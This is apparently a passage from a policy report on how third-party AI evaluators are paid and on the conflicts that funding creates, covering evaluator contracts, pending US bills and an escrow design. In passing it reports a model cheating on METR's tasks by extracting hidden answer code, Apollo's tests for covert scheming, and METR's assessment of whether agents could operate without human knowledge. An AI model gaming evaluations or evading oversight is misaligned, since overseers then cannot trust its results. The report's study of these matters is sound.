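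A donor can pay for computing when an evaluator only needs models that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant that the research group received in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, for its "compute budget". Epoch AI also publishes the month and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, whereas METR's general list of donors gives no amounts. Publishing them would let outsiders check how much METR depends on any one donor, as the rules on audit fees do for companies. Knowing the value of the free credits each developer provides would be equally useful.

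### Evaluators that accept payment

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation through direct payment, free credits or other help with the cost of using models, though some decline it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that payment never depends on an assessment's results. The same basic rule forbids contingent fees for company audits.

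However, the fees are much less public than audit fees. OpenAI's policy includes sample passages from its contracts, one of which makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Under that wording, an evaluator would apparently need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fees.

Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly works against what its developer wants. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for the safety document OpenAI published with the model. Under its stated policy, OpenAI would have offered Apollo payment, free credits or both. It is unclear whether Apollo accepted, or how much of its income comes from developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would exceed a limit like the 15% threshold for auditors.

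An evaluator that hopes to be bought by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because a sale would be worth far more to it than any testing fee. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a news report cited by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it was not trying to please a buyer, but another evaluator may accept such an offer.

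Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Their planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. Because Faculty is a commercial business, Anthropic presumably pays for this work. A single evaluation contract would matter little to a firm of Accenture's size but could matter a great deal to Faculty, just as Enron mattered more to Andersen's Houston office than to the whole firm. Accenture might also want other business from Anthropic, which an unwelcome evaluation could put at risk.

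### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

An evaluator that takes no money may still need the developer's permission to publish. In June 2026 METR released its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it.

METR had tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the time a human needs for software tasks that the model can complete half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures but considered none reliable.

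METR therefore relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Based on these scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. METR's most important conclusion thus depended on information from the audited party, and OpenAI would have had the legal right to block that conclusion to the extent that the information was not public.

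METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone, and METR was free to publish anything based only on public information. It still warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The contract passages published in 2025 give OpenAI broader powers than METR's informal understanding did. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish their research, and any finding made with an unreleased model is treated as OpenAI's confidential information. One passage ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, a frontier model is likely to be obsolete, so any warning about it would come too late.

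A right to block publication can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may soften its first draft to avoid an argument. METR said it changed nothing after OpenAI's review, but that doesn't rule out softening before the review. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing an evaluator from accidentally publishing its trade secrets, but it could protect them with a right to remove specific technical details instead of a right to approve the whole report.

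METR had already obtained better terms for a broader study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies studied, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no right to approve the public report and received a draft only a week before METR planned to publish it. The report assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

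They did have other ways to limit it. Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR explicitly reported only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the study without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. If one of the four had been unhappy with METR's private findings, it could have dropped out, and readers might never have known it took part.

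### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three levels of access for evaluators (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
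| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have third-tier access. Anthropic gives them computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

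This arrangement is a significant improvement on the terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. It resembles the use of resident examiners at large banks, except that a bank cannot choose its examiners. Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI both select who reviews them. Evaluators working at the company can see records it would never share outside its offices, but they are there at the company's invitation.

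SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That prospect may act somewhat like a contingent fee. Anthropic may well base its decision on SecureBio's competence and security, but SecureBio is doing this first review knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for moving up and letting someone else apply them.

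The terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that limits on access be made public. An evaluator with fewer donors and a smaller reputation might have secured weaker terms.

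### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that on 16 November the company announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" and said these would also support its commitments under a White House accord on AI. The assessors' tasks are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested.

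| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six; mainly pre-approved staff contacts |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards success) | One training run; a second, broader assessment is not yet final |
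| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI is giving Apollo and Transluce computing power and tools as well as access. Its policy of offering payment to all outside assessors would apply to these four, unless OpenAI has changed it since 2025. METR would have to decline payment under its own rules.

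The agreement with Apollo usefully bars OpenAI from requesting removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, but an employee's warning may still go unpublished for lack of other evidence.

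METR can set its own priorities for the chosen training run and design its own experiments within the agreed access and resources. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. A developer that limits an inspection to one training run can keep problems elsewhere out of the report without influencing the findings about that run.

### The critics and the replies

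Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme has concerned access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably keep quiet.

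Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This gives OpenAI a say over which individuals do the work, as well as which organisations. A company has good security reasons to vet people who will see its most sensitive systems, but it could also use this power to keep out a researcher known for being difficult. OpenAI could agree to reject people only for conflict of interest, lack of qualifications or security risk. The first two are the grounds on which Massachusetts applicants can reject a consultant.

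OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt. Thezvi, who is critical of the programme, still considers the four assessors good choices, but he points out that none of their assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

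Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn have been especially critical. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He described Altman's September promise as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even after the promise. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the dismissals could still make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

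Critics also question personal and financial ties between evaluators and developers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. In 2022, the center received about $1.5 million on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. The grant predates METR's separation from the center, and METR's current list of named donors does not include the grantmaker, so the connection is weak evidence of any influence on METR's work today. But it shows that money from independent donors can come with ties to a developer.

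Donations do not make an evaluator neutral, because donors may also have opinions about what it should find. People who give money to METR are likely to worry about AI catastrophes, and might lose interest if it kept reporting that the risks were low. That would push METR in the opposite direction from a developer's money, though probably less strongly, since METR has many donors and none of them controls its access to models.

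Evaluators and developers compete for the same small group of researchers. Barnes says METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work for a developer, because developers' arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. That is a good reason to hire from the same pool, but a researcher who expects to apply to a developer in two years may not want to embarrass it now. Evaluators could require a waiting period before staff join a developer, like the one for senior bank examiners, but they would lose some recruits because developers can already pay far more.

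The fear of losing access is harder to remedy, because it affects even an evaluator with generous donors and staff who don't plan to change jobs. Suppose an evaluator raises $10 million a year in donations and would lose a quarter of that if a leading developer stopped working with it. A harsh report that raises the chance of this by 20 percentage points costs the evaluator an expected $500,000 a year, even if the developer has never paid it anything. Researchers who joined to study unreleased models might also leave if the evaluator lost access to them.

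Developers also lose something if they shut out a respected evaluator, because others will ask why. METR's bargaining position has probably grown stronger as public concern about AI has risen. But a reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report argued that METR needs its relationships with the companies more than the companies need its evaluations. That seems right as long as developers can release models without outside review or choose a different reviewer.

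### Has funding changed any findings?

Some of the most direct evidence of pressure on an AI evaluation comes from METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report. METR writes that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the study and smaller decisions during it. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

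METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim it could not defend is ordinary good practice. The decision to avoid comparing companies is more troubling. Customers, investors and governments would like to know which company is least careful, and a company with a poor record gains the most when that information is left out. The companies had not paid METR for the study, so these concessions are evidence about the effect of depending on companies for access, but they do not show what effect a fee would have had.

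METR has also published findings that developers might have preferred to keep quiet. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same way. In March 2026 one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and in October a METR researcher and a Redwood Research colleague did the same at OpenAI. These reports are evidence that METR doesn't just tell developers what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence that it would report findings that would delay a release or cost a developer money, since a company has good reason to want to know about weaknesses it can fix.

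Testing the effect of payment would require a paid and an unpaid evaluator to examine the same model with the same access. METR and Apollo both assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR mainly measured its capabilities while Apollo looked for deception and sabotage, so any difference between their conclusions would be weak evidence of payment's effect. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better method, in which a developer gives two groups of evaluators the same model and tests, and a lottery decides which group the developer pays and which a donor pays.

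Even in that experiment, the evaluators would have to agree on how to count cheating before they saw any results. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lenient score reflected who had paid for it or an ordinary difference of opinion. Two honest evaluators could easily have published very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how they counted cheating.

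## Laws and proposals on paying AI evaluators

AI developers in the United States still largely decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and on what terms. Several bills in Congress would require the largest developers to accept outside inspections. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on payment, but it would still let each developer hire its own inspector, as listed companies hire their own auditors.

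### Two inspections under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House in July 2026. The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would create two separate inspections.

The first is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It would apply to "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment and its size cannot depend on the audit's results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

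"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO). This private body would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organisations.

The IVO would have the more important job, but the bill contains fewer rules about its fees. It bans result-dependent payments and financial interests only in its provisions on the annual audit. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days of enactment, and those rules could extend both bans to IVOs. The rules must also require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue. The bill doesn't say whether those reports would be public.

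An applicant for a licence must also demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is hard for a body that AI developers hire. There were roughly five frontier labs in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If all five hired the same IVO, paid it equally and were its only clients, each would supply 20% of its fees, which is above the 15% threshold that triggers extra safeguards for company auditors.

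### What the bans would miss

The bill does not define a financial interest. The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or a developer that has invested in the auditor. It is less clear whether an old unpaid bill would count, although SEC staff treat a large overdue debt owed to a company's auditor as a possible direct interest. The ban probably would not cover an auditor that hopes the developer will buy it, because neither yet owns a stake in the other.

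Individual evaluators may own shares in AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some qualified evaluators will come from these companies, whose staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. The FRONTIER Act would require the audit report to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, but the bill does not expressly bar shareholders from the audit team.

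Free computing credits are another gap, because a developer could pay every auditor the same flat fee and still give more credits to those it liked. The bill bars tying "any payment" to results, but a court might not count credits as a payment.

The main weakness is that a flat fee does not protect an auditor from losing future business. The bill sets no minimum term for an auditor or an IVO, and a developer can replace one without giving a reason. In the earlier invented example, the ban on contingent fees would not reduce the inspector's expected loss of $400,000 in future profit, though it might reduce the $90,000 expected loss from an unpaid fee. A developer that withheld payment because of an adverse report would probably be breaking the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but it could usually find another reason to dispute the invoice.

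The bill is stronger on suppression, because an IVO would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad. OpenAI's contract passages from 2025 protect evaluators far less, because they require OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator publishes.

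The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, but the Gujarat colleges checked a random 20% of visits, whereas an official would have to decide to order each extra assessment. The bill also does not require a different IVO to carry it out, so the original one could end up checking its own work.

### The November revision and the states

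The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July wording on payment may not be final.

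Under the revision, a state could probably require developers to put audit fees in escrow or accept an auditor assigned by a regulator, provided the rule counted as more protective than the federal one. The July version probably would have barred such requirements.

Illinois would be the obvious place to try an escrow or fee design because it requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. By the time the Illinois audits begin, developers may have been hiring auditors on their own terms for a year or more, and those terms may be hard to change.

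ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, objected that the July bill would have overridden state laws immediately, even though a private verification market would take years to set up. The bill's timetable partly supports this objection. If the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules on the last permitted day and licensed an IVO immediately, very large developers would then have a year to hire one, so the first IVO might not start work until about 18 months after enactment. Any delay in licensing would push that date back.

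### Government evaluators and registered ones

Two other federal proposals appeared in the week before 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but would also rely on IVOs for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

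The SAFE draft takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Like resident examiners at large banks, evaluators would not lose pay for reporting bad news, but politicians who disliked the findings could cut the agency's budget.

Commenting on a plan that relied on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are so few frontier labs. It also warned that a government testing requirement would be weaker if the agency couldn't keep up with every new model. That agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to compete for staff with developers that can pay far more. Hashim and colleagues also note that most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

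Anthropic has drafted an AI safety bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system in which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each developer and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Registration could keep out unqualified evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient registered evaluator unless someone else made the choice. Anthropic would be audited under its own bill, which is a reason to read the terms closely, but the duty to report to the government would make it harder for any developer to conceal a serious finding.

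### The White House accord

While Congress debates, six companies have already promised to hire auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some in December.

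Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. They aim to have a committee of independent directors meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

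None of these commitments covers fees or conflicts of interest, and none sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for a small piece of work with an evaluator it already knew. OpenAI has said its four embedded assessments, one lasting six weeks, will support its commitments under the accord.

The board committees could be useful if they, rather than managers, hired the evaluators, as audit committees hire auditors at listed companies. But the AI companies have promised only that their committees will review compliance.

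### Would competing verifiers be strict?

Supporters of IVOs want several of them to compete. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers improve their methods while the government can still revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill's flexibility because Congress would not have to write into law detailed technical standards that might be out of date within a year or two.

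This is a good argument for having more than one set of methods, but the developer picks the IVO. Audit firms that issued adverse opinions grew more slowly than lenient ones, and a second rating agency can make investors worse off by giving issuers an alternative. An IVO that is slow, expensive or strict could lose clients in the same way.

Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve those that were adequate. A developer could then, without anyone being dishonest, hire the IVO whose approved tests its models were most likely to pass. The bill would make it hard for a developer to hide the report of an IVO it had hired, but would not stop the developer from asking several IVOs for their informal views before signing a contract, as banks did with rating agencies before 2008.

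The threat of losing its licence should discourage an IVO from being lenient, and the threat is stronger the more clients it has. Suppose an IVO expects $20 million in future profit from each client, and an adverse report raises the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points. An honest adverse report then costs it $5 million in expected profit. If the government catches it being lenient, it loses its licence and, with it, the $20 million it expected from every client.

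| Clients | Profit lost with the licence | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 25% |
| 2 | $40 million | 12.5% |
| 5 | $100 million | 5% |

These figures are invented, but they follow DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms. There are only about five developers, so the more IVOs compete for them, the less each IVO has to lose. A single IVO serving all five would have the most to lose, but the government might not dare to revoke the industry's only licence.

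The bill would also remove much of an IVO's legal risk. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It would owe nothing for a cyberattack that did billions of dollars of damage but injured nobody. Small nonprofits might refuse to apply for a licence without some protection of this kind, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits is one of the main explanations for why company auditors are often strict with their biggest clients, and IVOs would have little reason to fear being sued.

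One rule on revocation creates the opposite incentive. If a model proves inadequately protected, the IVO that verified it can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This rewards an IVO for giving warnings. It may also encourage too many, since a long list of recommendations would protect the licence with little effort, but the risk of losing clients to other IVOs will probably limit the excess.

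The Commerce Department could assign licensed IVOs to developers, as the Franken amendment would have done with rating agencies. IVOs would no longer compete for clients, but they could still compete on methods and refine their tests. The government could still revoke licences and give more work to the best performers. Fathom's case for IVOs does not depend on developers choosing their own.

### A pooled fund

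Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators so that individual developers do neither. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and philanthropists could also contribute.

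Under one proposal, each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, and five companies would together pay roughly $50 million to $250 million. METR, one of the best-funded evaluators, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so even $50 million would add substantially to the field's funding.

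The fund would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and approve their methods. It would rotate evaluators after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated. If these measures worked, a developer would have little financial leverage over a strict evaluator. The evaluator would still need access to the developer's models, which Koivula and Tlaie list as a separate requirement.

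The fund's weak point is that companies would contribute voluntarily. Linking payments to spending is fair, but it makes the fund depend on the biggest spenders. If one company paid $50 million and four paid $10 million each, the largest would supply 56% of the money. It could not punish a particular evaluator, but it could threaten to leave, and the fund's managers would know which findings it had objected to. Companies would also have some discretion over which spending they counted as general-purpose AI.

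Koivula and Tlaie's historical model is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. It grew out of an association that more than 20 business owners founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association both inspected and insured boilers, so missing a fault could cost it money. The proposed AI fund would not pay for accidents its evaluators failed to foresee, so it would need another way to keep evaluations strict.

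### Insurers and levies

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers might charge lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible evaluations. A stronger version would have the insurer, which bears the losses, choose and pay the evaluator, as Ronen proposed for company audits.

Developers will buy such insurance only if they expect to be liable. The SAFE AI Act draft would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would help create a market. But Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike car accidents. An insurer can spread the cost of thousands of separate crashes, but a single AI failure might produce more claims than the insurer could pay. An insurer that expected to go bankrupt in a catastrophe would have little reason to spend money on preventing one.

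A compulsory levy would fix the main problem with the voluntary fund, which is that companies can leave it. The July FRONTIER Act contains a small levy. Large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary each year and pay a fee, and could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without paying it. The fees would cover only the cost of running the register, but Congress could use the same method to pay for assessments.

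The bill's specific fine for late payment is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is enough to enforce a registration fee, but larger fees would need a higher penalty. A company that owed $50 million might prefer the fine if the government did nothing else. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably be the more serious threat.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Rules on the money |
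|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), annual audit | Developer | Developer | No payment tied to results; no financial interest on either side |
| FRONTIER Act (July), IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, by implication | IVO must report its funding; other rules left to the Under Secretary |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, by implication | None among the published commitments |
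| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund, with companies' money | Each company might pay 0.05% of its AI capital spending |

### Who pays when the work grows

The FRONTIER Act's provisions on audits and IVOs do not create an escrow account. A developer would not have to deposit money in advance or top up a falling balance, and no rule covers leftover money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a contribution rate but no rule for a shortfall or surplus.

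An ordinary contract might be enough for the annual audit, because both sides can roughly predict the work. An IVO's workload is much harder to predict, because the IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would also have to file an additional report within seven days.

Suppose each report costs $2 million. Two reports a year would cost $4 million, but if an IVO became worried about a new model and began reporting every three months, the annual cost would be $8 million. The developer could therefore save money by hiring an IVO that worried less. The cost of each report may also rise, so a budget agreed in January might be too small by autumn. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models become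 harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment and demand a new report within weeks. Here too, the July bill gives the government no deposit to draw on and does not specify who would pay the IVO.

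## The cases compared, and an escrow design for AI evaluators tested

Each industry described so far divides control over the inspector differently, and some arrangements have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Case | Who chooses the inspector | Who sets the fee | Who holds the money | When it moves | Surplus | Who re-checks the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company audits | Audit committee | Committee and auditor | Company | By contract, sometimes late | No deposit, so none | Audit regulator | Many studies, with conflicting results |
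| South Korean assigned audits | Regulator | Company and auditor | Company | By contract | No deposit, so none | Regulator | Strong on higher fees, mixed on quality |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Issuer | Agency | Issuer | Only if the issuer uses the rating | No deposit, so none | Nobody | Strong that ratings were too high, weaker on the cause |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lottery | Researchers | Central pool | Per audit, with an accuracy bonus in the second year | Not tested | Engineering colleges | Strong for the whole package |
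| New Jersey planning escrow | Town | Town, at its usual rates | Town | Monthly, from a deposit | Refund | Nobody, though a county board reviews disputed bills | Decades of use, no test of accuracy |
| Levy-funded regulators | Regulator, from its own staff | Regulator or legislature | Regulator | Regular charges on the whole industry | Usually lowers later charges | A second regulator, at some banks | Strong that regulators differ, weak that fees explain it |
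| Frontier AI evaluators | Developer | Developer and evaluator, or donors | Developer or donors | By private contract or grant | Terms rarely public | Nobody routinely | A few case histories |

### What the better-supported designs share

Only Gujarat's package of random assignment, central payment and back-checks has been tested in a randomised trial. The other evidence supports changing who chooses the inspector, and re-checking the inspector's work, more than it supports changing who holds the money. Strict auditors lose clients, banks shopped for generous ratings, and Countrywide changed regulators when scrutiny increased. In Gujarat, even auditors whom plants still hired and paid became more accurate after a recent back-check. No study isolates the effect of having a third party hold the fee, which is the main thing an escrow account does.

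The effect of outside selection varies across the cases. South Korea assigns auditors, but researchers disagree about whether its audits have improved. One likely reason for the difference from Gujarat is that many auditors there were inventing their figures, which left a lot of room for improvement, whereas Korean auditors already faced lawsuits and official reviews. State bank examiners were also more lenient than federal ones, even though the banks did not pick them.

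Outside selection also creates a pricing problem. Korea let assigned auditors negotiate their fees, which rose sharply, while Gujarat fixed the fee near the cost of a proper audit. Any scheme that assigns AI evaluators would also need a rule for setting fees.

### An illustrative escrow account

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list several ways to pay evaluators without making them depend directly on the developer, including through insurers, levies and pools run by a regulator. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Some of them work for evaluators, which would gain from better funding. Escrow is a smaller change than any of these options, since one developer and one evaluator could set it up by contract.

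The scheme below is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. The developer still chooses the evaluator.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | $5 million for planned work and $1 million for extra work |
| Opening deposit | $2 million |
| Minimum balance | $1 million, after subtracting work done but not yet billed |
| Top-up | Back to $2 million, or by whatever remains of the budget if that is less, within 10 business days |
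| Penalty for missing the deadline | 1% of the missing sum per day, a public notice, and no new model release until the developer pays |
| Account holder | A trust company that does no other business with either side |
| Disputes | The holder pays the invoice first; an independent adjudicator then rules on hours and rates within 15 business days |
| Computing credits | $2 million at list price, recorded separately, with a spending limit for each project |

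The budget is about a twelfth of the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026. It would pay for much more than the shorter exercises evaluators now carry out. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring systems, for example, took one employee three weeks.

The minimum balance is larger than the biggest monthly bill the two sides expect, and it accounts for unbilled work. This avoids the weakness in New Jersey's 10% trigger.

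The adjudicator approves spending from the extra $1 million, because a developer with that power could refuse to pay for following up a worrying result. The adjudicator cannot reduce a fee on the grounds that a finding is wrong or unwelcome, since that would make the fee contingent on the finding.

Credits need their own ledger because a dollar of free computing is worth less than a dollar in cash. The list price may be well above the developer's cost, so a developer paying in credits would meet its obligations cheaply and leave the evaluator unable to pay its staff. The developer would have to commit the credits at the start of the year and could not withdraw them after a bad report. The evaluator could also spend cash on a competitor's models.

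The design limits spending on each project because of the theft of METR's credits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that METR later added spending alerts where it could. A daily cap for the whole organisation might not have stopped the theft. The inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $67,000 for each day on site, and a cap high enough to allow that would also have allowed the thieves' average of about $29,000 a day. A total limit of $50,000 on the stolen key would have ended the theft in about two days.

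### One year in the account

In this example the developer releases a major model in June and has a serious incident in September.

| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening deposit, January | +$2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Tests of existing models, January to March | −$1,100,000 | $900,000 |
| Top-up | +$1,100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Evaluation before release, April and May | −$1,500,000 | $500,000 |
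| Top-up | +$1,500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Routine work, June to August | −$900,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Incident investigation, September | −$600,000 | $500,000 |
| Top-up, limited by the annual budget | +$1,400,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Disputed hours repaid by the evaluator | +$30,000 | $1,930,000 |
| Routine work, October to December | −$1,000,000 | $930,000 |

The developer deposits the full $6 million, and the evaluator keeps $5.07 million. The remaining $930,000 consists of $500,000 for planned work that cost less than expected, $400,000 from the fund for extra work, and the $30,000 repayment. These figures exclude interest. The evaluator also uses $1.3 million of its computing credits, including $400,000 for the September investigation.

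### Attempts to game the account

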